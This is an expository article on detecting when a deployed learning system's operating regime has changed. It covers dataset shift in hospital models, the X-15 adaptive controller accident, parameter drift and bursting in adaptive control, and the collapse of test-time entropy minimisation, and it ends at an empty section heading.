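# Detecting that a deployed learning system's operating regime has changed

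## What a change of regime is, and why a learner needs to know of it

Regime-change detection means deciding, from the data a deployed learning system receives, whether the conditions it runs under have changed. A learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from data, such as a model that scores hospital patients for risk, a filter for card fraud, or a flight controller that keeps re-estimating how the aircraft responds. Its operating regime consists of its inputs, the way outcomes depend on those inputs, and the state of its own sensors, actuators and software. The change point is the moment when the process generating the data changes. Operators are rarely told when a change point occurs, so they have to infer it from data that also fluctuate by chance.

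The problem is older than machine learning. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces the earliest results to Walter Shewhart and E. S. Page, who worked on statistical quality control. Control engineers call it fault detection, and machine-learning researchers call it concept drift or dataset shift. Planned monitoring is still uncommon, even where errors are dangerous. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found plans for surveillance after deployment in only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

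### The system, the detector and the adaptation rule

Any arrangement for handling such changes has three parts: the deployed system, a detector (or monitor), and an adaptation rule. The detector checks a stream of data and raises an alarm when the data differ far enough from what the old regime would produce. The adaptation rule determines when and how the system changes.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built all three and ran them on past records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The system was a neural network that estimated every 24 hours a patient's chance of dying in hospital within two weeks. The detector compared the network's outputs for patients from the last 14 days with its outputs for earlier patients. When the difference passed a statistical threshold, the adaptation rule retrained the network on recent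 records. Retraining on the previous 60 days of records worked best, and this window allowed for the delay in recording outcomes. Because of that delay, the detector did not use outcomes.

The parts can be people rather than software. In April 2020 the AI governing committee at the University of Michigan's hospital decided to stop using a common model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses complained of too many alerts. In effect, the nurses were the detector and the committee applied the rule. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever meant.

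### Kinds of shift

Take a model of this sort, which predicts which patients on a ward will deteriorate. Write X for what the model receives (age, pulse, temperature, laboratory results) and Y for what happens to the patient. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the hospital might take over a rural practice and its wards fill with older patients, but a given set of readings still carries the same risk. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. In a bad winter more patients deteriorate, but their readings follow the same pattern as those of patients who deteriorated in summer. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same readings now carry a different risk.

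Label shift also changes P(Y | X), here the probability that a patient with given signs will deteriorate, as the table of shift types in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) records. Suppose that 60% of patients who will deteriorate show a certain pattern of fever and fast pulse, against 10% of the others. If 5% of the ward deteriorates, Bayes' rule puts the risk for a patient with that pattern at 24%. If 15% does, the risk is 51%, although the pattern is as common within each group as before. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call any change in P(Y | X) "real drift", which would include this case. Label shift is still worth distinguishing because rescaling the old scores to the new base rate corrects it, whereas a concept shift in the narrower sense requires learning the relation between signs and outcome again.

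The kind of shift an event produces depends partly on the model's inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on data from before vaccination to predict deaths from COVID-19, which would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards. This is concept shift if the inputs omit vaccination status. Including it would make much of the change covariate shift towards vaccinated patients, though the old data would include no such patients from whom to learn their risk.

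The sepsis alerts show how hard the kinds are to separate in practice. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%, to 6,634. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients, but if alerts had stayed at 953, the fall in patients would have raised the share only to 14%. The rest of the rise could have come from sicker patients, which is covariate shift, or from viral fevers that the model scored as bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift. Finlayson and colleagues give the second explanation in their letter. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy,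 so their counts are consistent with either explanation.

Not every shift does damage, so Dolin and colleagues propose one test for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has dropped by more than a stated tolerance. A shift is harmful if it raises the system's error beyond such a tolerance. It is hard to predict which changes will be harmful. Finlayson and colleagues' letter includes high-sensitivity troponin assays, a newer blood test for heart damage, among its standard warnings, yet Subasri and colleagues found no shift in the data when two of the Toronto hospitals adopted one in 2015. They did find a shift when one hospital changed how many of two other blood tests it ran, and the model's predictions for patients with respiratory disease got worse.

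### Tempo and origin

Changes also differ in how they arrive. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) describes an abrupt change: new US billing codes for sepsis led, effectively overnight, to a 2.8-fold rise in recorded cases of severe sepsis. Other changes are gradual. As statins spread, models of cardiovascular risk slowly lost their calibration. Some changes recur, as influenza does every winter. Some authors divide the slow changes further. In *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025), drift is gradual if old and new data arrive mixed together for a period, and incremental if the data move continuously through intermediate states.

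How quickly a regime changes and whether it recurs matter for both the detector and the rule. Comparing this week with last week will detect the change in billing codes but miss the gradual change in statin use, because neighbouring weeks differ little. A system that discards its winter model each spring has to learn it again in November, which is why Finlayson and colleagues suggest keeping separate models for different times of year.

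A model's performance can also drop when the world it describes has not changed. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that deteriorated suddenly when the hospital switched its record-keeping software from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software stored the same measurements in a slightly different form, and the researchers restored the model by modifying its inputs. Huyen (2022), in course notes for a Stanford class on machine-learning systems, warns that a large share of what looks like shift on a monitoring dashboard comes from internal errors, such as bugs in the data pipeline or wrongly filled missing values. Huyen also reports that two Google engineers reviewed 96 breakdowns in a large machine-learning pipeline and found that 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning. The review included all kinds of breakdowns, not only apparent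 shifts, so it supports the warning only loosely.

The right response depends on this distinction. The model should learn from the new data if patients have changed, but not if a thermometer reads two degrees high. In that case, it would learn to fit the fault and be wrong again when someone replaces the thermometer.

### Four cases and what each costs

Leave faults aside for a moment. The regime has changed or it has not, and the system adapts or it does not.

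| | Regime unchanged | Regime changed |
|---|---|---|
| **System adapts** | Wasted computing and staff time; the new version may be worse than the old | Cost of retraining, but most of the later error disappears |
| **System stays as it is** | No cost | Errors accumulate until someone acts |

Needless adaptation wastes computing and can also harm the model. According to Subasri and colleagues, the risks of continual updating are overfitting, the loss of what the model learned earlier, and feedback loops in which a model's outputs shape its future training data.

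*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) turns the table into a rule. Let P(shift) be the probability that the regime has changed. Retraining costs a certain amount whatever the truth is (the "churn cost"). Not retraining costs nothing if the regime is stable and a "bias cost" if it has changed, so the expected cost of waiting is P(shift) times the bias cost. Retraining is therefore worthwhile when

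P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

If a stale model costs twenty times as much as retraining, the operator should retrain once the probability of a change reaches 5%. If it costs only twice as much, the threshold is 50%. The rule is useful mainly because applying it requires an estimate of both costs. It assumes that retraining works and takes effect immediately, but neither is guaranteed. *When to Retrain* (2026) stresses that the old model keeps making predictions while its replacement is trained. If a broken sensor caused the change, retraining is harmful even when the change is certain.

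The two errors in the table have counterparts in the detector. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Statisticians usually measure the false alarm rate by the average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm if nothing ever changes. A detector that examined fresh data once a day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, would have an average run length of 100 days.

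There is a trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. In a worked example in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a procedure detects a change in the mean 60 samples after it happens, and an attempt to detect it sooner causes a false alarm at sample 112 of the same data. A delay of 60 samples is one second for a sensor that reports 60 times a second and two months for a daily count. Much of the statistical theory concerns rules that achieve the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms.

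### Why one learning rate is not enough

A designer might try to avoid the decision by letting the system learn at a constant rate for ever. The simplest learner of this kind is the exponentially weighted average, which after each observation x moves its estimate z a fixed fraction η of the way towards it:

z(t) = (1 − η) z(t−1) + η x(t)

Suppose each observation is the true value plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. While the true value is constant, the estimate fluctuates around it. An observation made j steps ago has weight η(1 − η)^j, and Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* sums the squares of these weights to show that the variance of the estimate settles at σ²η/(2 − η). The steady error is therefore σ√(η/(2 − η)). If the true value then jumps, the expected gap between the estimate and the true value is multiplied by 1 − η with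 each observation, so it halves after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − η) observations.

| Step η | Steady error | Observations to halve the gap after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 σ | 69 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 σ | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 σ | 3 |

No value of η gives both a small steady error and a short halving time. For small steps, the steady error varies with the square root of η and the halving time with 1/η, so halving the steady error makes the learner four times slower. Slow adaptation is a serious problem on a hospital ward. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. In 28 days, an average with step 0.01, updated daily, would have covered a quarter of the distance to a new level.

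A learner given the date of the jump can discard everything earlier and take the plain average of what follows, whose error after n observations is σ/√n. This average matches the best accuracy of the fast average after 9 observations and that of the slow one after 199, and it continues to improve. A reliable signal of change makes this improvement possible, at least for a single clean jump.

*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) proves that, over a certain range of movement, a well-chosen constant step comes within a constant factor of the smallest possible worst-case error, even against methods that can use future observations. But to choose that step, the designer would have to know in advance how the true value will move and how noisy the data will be. For the exponential average, the step that minimises Khodadadian's error bound is the cube root of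 2W/(σ²T), where T is the number of observations and W is the sum of the squared movements of the true value. If the true value moves by 2σ in total over 1,000 observations, the formula gives a step of 0.2 when the movement happens in one jump and 0.02 when it is spread evenly.

Correlated noise makes the problem worse, because a run of errors in the same direction looks like a change. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the day before, the steady error rises to 0.12σ for a step of 0.01 and 0.51σ for a step of 0.2, according to a formula in the same paper. Hospital data are likely to be correlated in this way, because many of today's patients were there yesterday.

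### Passive and active adaptation

The exponential average is an example of passive adaptation, in which the system keeps updating whether or not anything has changed. Retraining on a fixed nightly schedule is also passive. In active adaptation, the system updates when a detector raises an alarm. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) credits the distinction to a 2014 survey by João Gama and colleagues.

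With passive adaptation, the designer sets the trade-off between noise and lag in advance by choosing a step size or a schedule. With active adaptation, the trade-off depends on the alarm threshold, and the system is subject to the detector's false alarms and delay. A system can also combine the two, for instance by using a small step normally and a much larger one for a while after an alarm.

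## How adaptive controllers fail when their change signal misleads them

Control engineers encountered the problem with passive adaptation in aircraft in the 1960s. A feedback controller measures the difference between what a machine is doing and what it should be doing, then multiplies that difference by a factor called the gain to set the correction. The machine responds sluggishly if the gain is too low, but if it is too high, each correction overshoots because actuators take time to move, and the machine starts to oscillate. The right gain depends on the operating regime. In dense air, a small movement of an aircraft's tail turns it sharply, while at the edge of the atmosphere the same movement has almost no effect.

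An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, using a measurable quantity that its designers chose because it changes when the regime changes. If other things can also change that quantity, or hide a change in it, adaptation can itself cause a failure.

### The MH-96 and its only signal

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Its highest flights took it above almost all of the atmosphere. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives a range of dynamic pressure, the force of the oncoming air per unit of area, from near zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. Designers often handle such a range with a gain schedule, which sets the controller's gain from measured airspeed and pressure. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, instead carried the MH-96, an adaptive system from Honeywell that used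 no air data.

In pitch and roll, the MH-96 compared the aircraft's actual rotation rate with the rate a simple model computed from the pilot's stick movement. It multiplied the difference by a variable gain and sent the result to the tail surfaces. The system kept raising the gain until the aircraft was on the verge of instability, where a small, steady oscillation called a limit cycle appears. When the oscillation grew past a preset size, the system lowered the gain again.

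Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the rule as

y = |G_f(s) δ_ad| − k_set

Here δ_ad is the adaptive command to the control surfaces, G_f is a filter that passes only frequencies around 0.5 Hz, and k_set is the size of oscillation the designers were willing to accept. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. The rule therefore raises the gain when there is no oscillation, on the assumption that a higher gain is then safe.

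This worked well for most of the system's 65 flights. As the aircraft descended into thicker air, its tail surfaces became more effective, the loop began to oscillate and the system lowered the gain. For flights out of the atmosphere, NASA considered the X-15-3 better than the two aircraft with conventional fixed-gain systems, though pilots rated them about equally in most other phases of flight. The adaptive gain also made up for some component failures, so pilots did not notice them.

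But oscillation in the chosen band did not always mean that flight conditions had changed. Sharp stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise could also produce it, lowering the gain needlessly. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the system so much that the pilot switched from automatic to manual firing of the reaction controls, the small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for the tail to work.

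The opposite error, too much gain, was more dangerous. The mechanical linkage had some slack, so a small oscillation could die out there without moving the tail. During re-entry the gain could therefore stay at its maximum after the air had become too thick for it. Saturation had a similar effect. A large, slow command could push the electronic signal to its limit, where it could not also carry a small, fast oscillation. The filter's output then fell and the gain rose when the aircraft needed less of it. NASA describes two flights on which this happened and the pilot briefly lost control in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll and the demand in pitch had used up all their available movement.

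### The flight of 15 November 1967

The X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight with the MH-96, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The following times come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15-3 leaves the B-52 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
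| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment, further than planned, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control reports that the aircraft has passed its peak, at about 261,000 feet |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the reaction rockets |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
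| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and drives the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce these events in a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spin. Its adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. They attribute this to a change in the actuator so large that no gain available to the MH-96 could have restored control.

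The match shows that such a loss would have been enough to cause much of what happened, but it is weaker evidence that the loss occurred. Dydek and colleagues worked without flight recordings and took the sequence of events from radio transcripts. Their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. The simulated damage was also permanent, whereas in Barshi and colleagues' timeline the electrical disturbance ended 44 seconds before the limit cycle began.

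Barshi and colleagues instead describe a chain of failures. NASA had not required environmental tests for the experiment whose motor arced. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. Adams's main attitude instrument had two modes, and he probably mistook one for the other. He also appears to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he took direct control of the rockets. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

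The people on the ground had better evidence of trouble than the gain rule used. From 10:31:07 the telemetry was erratic, and its altitude and velocity readings disagreed with the radar. One member of the team told the flight controller that the control servos were moving more than normal. Yet at 10:33:25 the flight controller told Adams he was a little high but in "real good shape". Adams reported the spin 36 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the signs were clear. Nobody can test that judgement, but it rests on warnings available at the time.

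*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures, partly through their effect on the pilot's decisions. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* names the electrical fault as the initiating event and the control system as a contributor. The break-up needs a separate explanation, because Adams had come out of the spin by then. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads from the oscillating control surfaces. The 1971 NASA report puts more weight on the aircraft's own motions, which continued because the saturated system could no longer damp them. On both accounts, the MH-96 removed the chance of recovery in the last seconds.

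*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that the accident was still the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### Parameter drift

The MH-96 had no mathematical proof of stability. In the 1970s researchers developed adaptive controllers with such proofs, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic structure of the machine. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these controllers can become unstable when that assumption is slightly wrong. A timeline of the field by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) places this counterexample at the beginning of robust adaptive control.

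Their controller belongs to a family known as model reference adaptive control. A reference model produces the output that the machine ought to have, and the error e is the measured output minus the model's output. The command to the machine is

u = k_r r + k_y y

where r is the desired value, y is the measured output, and k_r and k_y are the two gains that adapt. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the error times the signal that the gain multiplies:

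dk/dt = −γ e w

with w = r for k_r and w = y for k_y. The constant γ sets the speed of learning. If the output is too high while r is positive, for example, k_r falls. The error is the controller's only evidence that its gains are wrong.

In the counterexample, the designer models a machine whose output settles at twice the command, with a time constant of one second. The real machine also has a much faster response that the model leaves out. Engineers call such omitted behavior unmodelled dynamics, and every physical system has some.

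The simplest of the simulations keeps the desired value at zero and adds a constant disturbance of 3 to the output. For the controller, this is the same as a sensor that reads three units too high. The reference model's output is zero, so the error and the measured output are the same number, and the rule for k_y becomes

dk_y/dt = −γ y²

A square is never negative, so k_y can only fall. If adaptation is slow compared with the machine, the measured output stays close to 3/(1 − 2k_y). This shrinks as k_y falls, so the controller appears to be improving. The designer's model is stable for any negative k_y, but the real machine becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17. With γ = 1 and the starting value of −0.65 that Rohrs and colleagues used, this takes roughly 800 seconds. In their simulation, the output likewise appeared settled for a long time before the system became unstable.

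A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance, so with an offset of 0.3 instead of 3, instability would take about 22 hours to appear, and a short test would miss it.

Disturbances that average to zero can also cause drift. Suppose the error contains the wave a sin(ωt + φ) and the signal w contains c sin(ωt), at the same frequency. The average of their product is ½ac cos φ, which is usually not zero, so the gain moves steadily in one direction. With a desired value of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin(8t), the output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation while k_y drifted until the controller became unstable. With a constant desired value, Rohrs and colleagues found the same drift at every disturbance frequency they tried.

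They also found that the system could become unstable faster. At 16.1 radians per second, the fast dynamics delay the response by half a cycle, so corrections reinforce the error. A desired value that oscillated at this frequency made the system unstable within 20 seconds, while a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did not. Designers can keep dangerous frequencies out of their commands, but disturbances may still contain them.

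Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that this slow instability does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. A fixed controller with the same constant disturbance would have had a constant error and stayed stable. Learning made the system worse because the rule adjusted the gains in response to an error they had not caused.

The practical importance of the result was controversial. In an earlier report under the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". The 1985 version limits this conclusion to the algorithms as published, on machines with unmodelled dynamics, and raises the question of how adaptive systems already in use differ from the theoretical ones. The narrower conclusion was fair, since engineers often add protections that the published algorithms lacked.

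### Persistent excitation and bursting

The gains can drift because the data do not determine them. Suppose the machine should settle at a constant desired value. Its output settles at twice the command, so it settles at the desired value whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5. Both (1.5, −1) and (20.5, −20) satisfy this condition, but the second pair makes the real machine unstable. While everything is constant, measuring the settled output cannot distinguish the two pairs.

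Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. A vector of signals w(t) is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ w(τ) w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, with the integral running from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. In words, within every window of length T the signals vary enough, and in enough different ways, to determine every combination of the parameters. Two constant signals fail the test, because they always keep the same ratio to each other. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström describes the difference geometrically: a step command leaves a whole line of gains at which the system can rest, and disturbances push the gains along it. A sinusoidal command leaves a single point.

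Richer data only partly solve the problem. With sufficient excitation, the idealised system returns to its correct gains exponentially fast and can then tolerate some disturbance and modelling error, though Rohrs and colleagues warn that the amount may be extremely small. The excitation also has to be mostly at low frequencies, because high frequencies excite dynamics missing from the model. It also conflicts with the operator's goal of keeping a chemical process or an aircraft steady, because it means disturbing the system on purpose.

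A system that is steady most of the time can therefore get into a cycle that engineers call bursting. Anderson describes it in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). The cycle runs as follows:

1. The controller works well, and its signals become nearly constant.
2. The data no longer determine the parameters, and noise moves them along directions that make no visible difference to the output.
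3. The parameters cross into a region where the loop is unstable, and the output starts to oscillate.
4. The oscillation excites the system, so the data are informative again and the parameters quickly return to good values.
5. The oscillation dies away, the signals become quiet, and the drift resumes.

A burst can look like a sudden change in the environment, although the environment has not changed. An operator who examines the data from just before the burst will find unusually good performance.

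The X-15's engineers had already seen something very similar during development. Slack in the linkage sometimes left the control system with almost no motion to measure. According to the 1971 NASA report, the gain then drifted above its safe value until a larger movement took up the slack and the controls shook briefly. The engineers changed the gain computer so that it cut the gain before the pilot could notice the shaking. This made the shaking smaller but didn't remove its cause.

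Later work treats bursting as a limit on a whole class of methods. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) derives a lower bound on the worst-case performance of many estimation algorithms when excitation is insufficient and disturbances are present. The exact pattern of bursts is harder to predict. Espana and Praly (1993) study bursts as nonlinear dynamics, in which they may come at irregular intervals and may be sensitive to small differences in the starting state.

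### Limits, leakage and dead zones

Three common remedies change the rule for updating the parameters. Projection stops a parameter at a boundary that the designer fixed in advance. Leakage adds a constant pull towards a trusted value k₀:

dk/dt = −γ e w − λ(k − k₀)

A dead zone sets the rate of change to zero whenever the error is smaller than some width.

The results of the constant-disturbance example depend heavily on the settings. The values below assume γ = 1, a disturbance that builds up slowly to 3, and leakage towards the starting gain of −0.65.

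| Remedy | A setting that works | A setting that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Boundary at −10: k_y stops there | Boundary at −20: k_y passes −17 first |
| Leakage | λ = 0.01: k_y stops near −6 | λ = 0.0001: k_y passes −17 |
| Dead zone | Width 1: k_y stops at −1 | Width 0.05: k_y passes −17 |

To choose a good setting, the designer has to know roughly where the real machine becomes unstable, which depends on the dynamics missing from the model.

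Projection has the smallest drawbacks while the right parameters lie inside the boundary. If a regime change moves them outside it, the controller can never reach them. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a form of projection protects against unmodelled dynamics, but their proof covers only linear systems whose full state can be measured.

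Leakage pulls the controller's parameters toward k₀ even when the data are accurate, so some error usually remains. In quiet periods it returns the parameters to k₀, erasing what the controller has learned. This is safe if k₀ still suits the machine, but if the regime has changed and k₀ no longer keeps the machine stable, leakage can itself cause bursts.

Dydek and colleagues combined a boundary with leakage in a replacement for the MH-96. Its parameters adapt freely until their combined size passes a limit, and then leakage pulls them towards zero. The replacement also corrects the change signal by using the known limits of the control surfaces to calculate how much of the error comes from saturation, and it adapts only to the rest. With the same 80% loss of effectiveness, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. Dydek and colleagues infer that a modern controller would have brought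 every X-15 flight home safely, but one simulated failure is too little evidence for that. The simulation also ignored the dynamics of the rate sensors, and the instruments were among the things that failed on the real flight.

NASA has taken a more cautious approach with its Space Launch System rocket, whose control system borrows ideas from the X-15. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes a conventional gain-scheduled controller with an adaptive multiplier on top. The multiplier rises when the rocket responds more sluggishly than a reference model and falls when high-frequency oscillation appears in the commands. Leakage pulls it back towards 1, and fixed limits keep it between 0.5 and 2. This system returns to a tested setting when it detects neither sluggishness nor oscillation, whereas the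 MH-96 raised its gain whenever it detected no oscillation.

The drawback is that the adaptive part can correct only moderate errors. The stability proof is also incomplete. With some changes to the design, it covers the error-driven gain increase and the leakage, but not the gain reduction in response to oscillation, which is the part most similar to the MH-96. NASA therefore also simulated extreme cases and calculated how much variation in gain the rocket could tolerate. An earlier version of the controller had also flown an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion through more than 100 trajectories.

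Unlike the other two remedies, a dead zone determines when the system learns at all. It acts as a crude change detector, switching learning on when the size of the current error exceeds the zone's width. A wider zone causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. If the errors are independent and normally distributed and the width is three standard deviations, an error falls outside the zone about once in 370 observations when nothing has changed. If the average error then shifts by one standard deviation, the first error outside the zone comes after about 44 observations on average.

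The dead-zone rule is crude partly because it has no memory. Forty errors in a row that are all slightly too high are strong evidence of a change, but the rule discards each one because it lies inside the dead zone. The rule also cannot distinguish between causes of error. In the example with a width of 1, the offset still moved k_y from −0.65 to −1 before the error fell inside the dead zone, so the controller adapted to a measurement fault, though not by enough to do harm.

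Åström's commentary proposes monitoring the excitation of the commands when they may not be informative. If excitation is too low, the system can either add a deliberate perturbation or switch adaptation off. Åström sums this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". The check would stop the drift in step 2 of a burst, when the error is small and nothing seems wrong, but it would not catch a biased sensor whose readings vary enough to pass the test.

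## How models that update themselves on unlabelled data collapse

An adaptive flight controller can measure its error by comparing the aircraft's response with the desired response from a reference model, but a deployed image classifier usually has no correct answers to compare with until people label the new images. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on the unlabelled data it receives. The update usually reduces the model's own uncertainty, a proxy for error that can be computed without labels. A model can steadily reduce its uncertainty while getting worse at its task.

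### How Tent updates a model

Much of the field builds on Tent (short for "test entropy"), which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. It starts from a trained neural network that gives each possible class a probability. Such networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract the mean μ from each internal signal x, divide by the standard deviation σ, and apply a scale γ and a shift β learned in training:

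x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

For each batch of images, Tent takes these steps:

1. It calculates μ and σ from the current batch, in place of the values stored during training.
2. It predicts a class for every image.
3. It calculates the average entropy of the predictions.
4. It moves every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy, and keeps the new values for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. The entropy of a prediction is

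H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same.

Wang and colleagues justify this objective with two correlations. On artificially corrupted photographs, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the model's loss. The argument suits covariate shift, in which fog or camera noise changes the image but not the right answer. It suits concept shift less well, because the right answer itself changes and the model can be confident and wrong before it begins updating.

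On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of the reduction came from step 1, which uses no entropy and cut the error to 17.3% by itself. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Why one constant answer satisfies the objective

With two classes, a prediction of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056, against 0.693 for an even split. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. Consider a batch of 50 cats and 50 dogs:

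| Predictions | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for every image, with 99% confidence | 100% | 0.056 |
| "Cat" for every image, with 99% confidence | 50% | 0.056 |
| "Cat" for every image, with 99.9% confidence | 50% | 0.008 |

The last row has the lowest entropy, so Tent's objective prefers it to a perfect classifier that is slightly less confident.

The gradient shows how a model gets there. Let z be the log-odds of "cat", so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then

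dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy moves z further from zero, whichever side it is on, so a wrong answer with 60% confidence moves towards certainty just as a right one does. The gradient almost vanishes near certainty. Its size peaks at about 0.22, when the confidence is 82%, and is only 0.007 at 99.9%. Once a model gives one confident answer to everything, the objective therefore barely changes it, and any change makes the model more confident in that answer.

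Wang and colleagues recognised that optimising a single prediction has this trivial solution, and argued that using a batch prevents it because all the images share the same parameters. Sharing parameters stops Tent from adjusting each image separately, but Tent can still give every image the same answer. Han, Na and Hwang (2025) show this happening in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*. Tent's accuracy dropped sharply at the third corruption in a sequence, and its predictions stopped depending on the image. A lower learning rate can keep Tent stable, but Tent then adapts less.

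Other ways of learning from a model's own predictions carry the same risk. Han and colleagues also tested pseudo-labelling, which treats the predictions as correct labels. Its error rose from 45.7% on images with artificial frost to 93.8% on the next corruption, fog, and was at least 98.5% on every corruption after that.

### Why accuracy rises first

Tent can improve accuracy even though low entropy is a poor guide to correctness, and reinforcing answers that were already right does not explain most of the gain. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed every image that the network had initially classified correctly and adapted it on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when no images were removed.

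Their explanation concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images before it classifies them. Tent pulls the embeddings into tighter clusters. At first the clusters stay close to where the training images of each class lay, and the tighter clustering helps the classifier. Later the clusters move away from those positions, and accuracy falls. Clustering improved in more than 98% of cases during both phases, so it can't be used to detect the start of the second phase. The distance from the training embeddings can be used, but measuring it requires training data that a deployed system often lacks.

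In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect in a two-dimensional example. They drew points from two overlapping clouds, one per class, then rotated the data slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the line between the classes. Tent could adjust only the scale of each dimension. Points far from the decision boundary get confident predictions, so entropy falls when the model gives more weight to a direction in which the points are widely spread. With a noise variance of 4, accuracy rose and stayed high. With a variance of 25, the model reached a good set of weights but kept giving more weight to the noisy direction and lost its accuracy. All 60,000 steps used the same 300,000 points, so adaptation alone caused the loss of accuracy.

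### Long streams and scheduled resets

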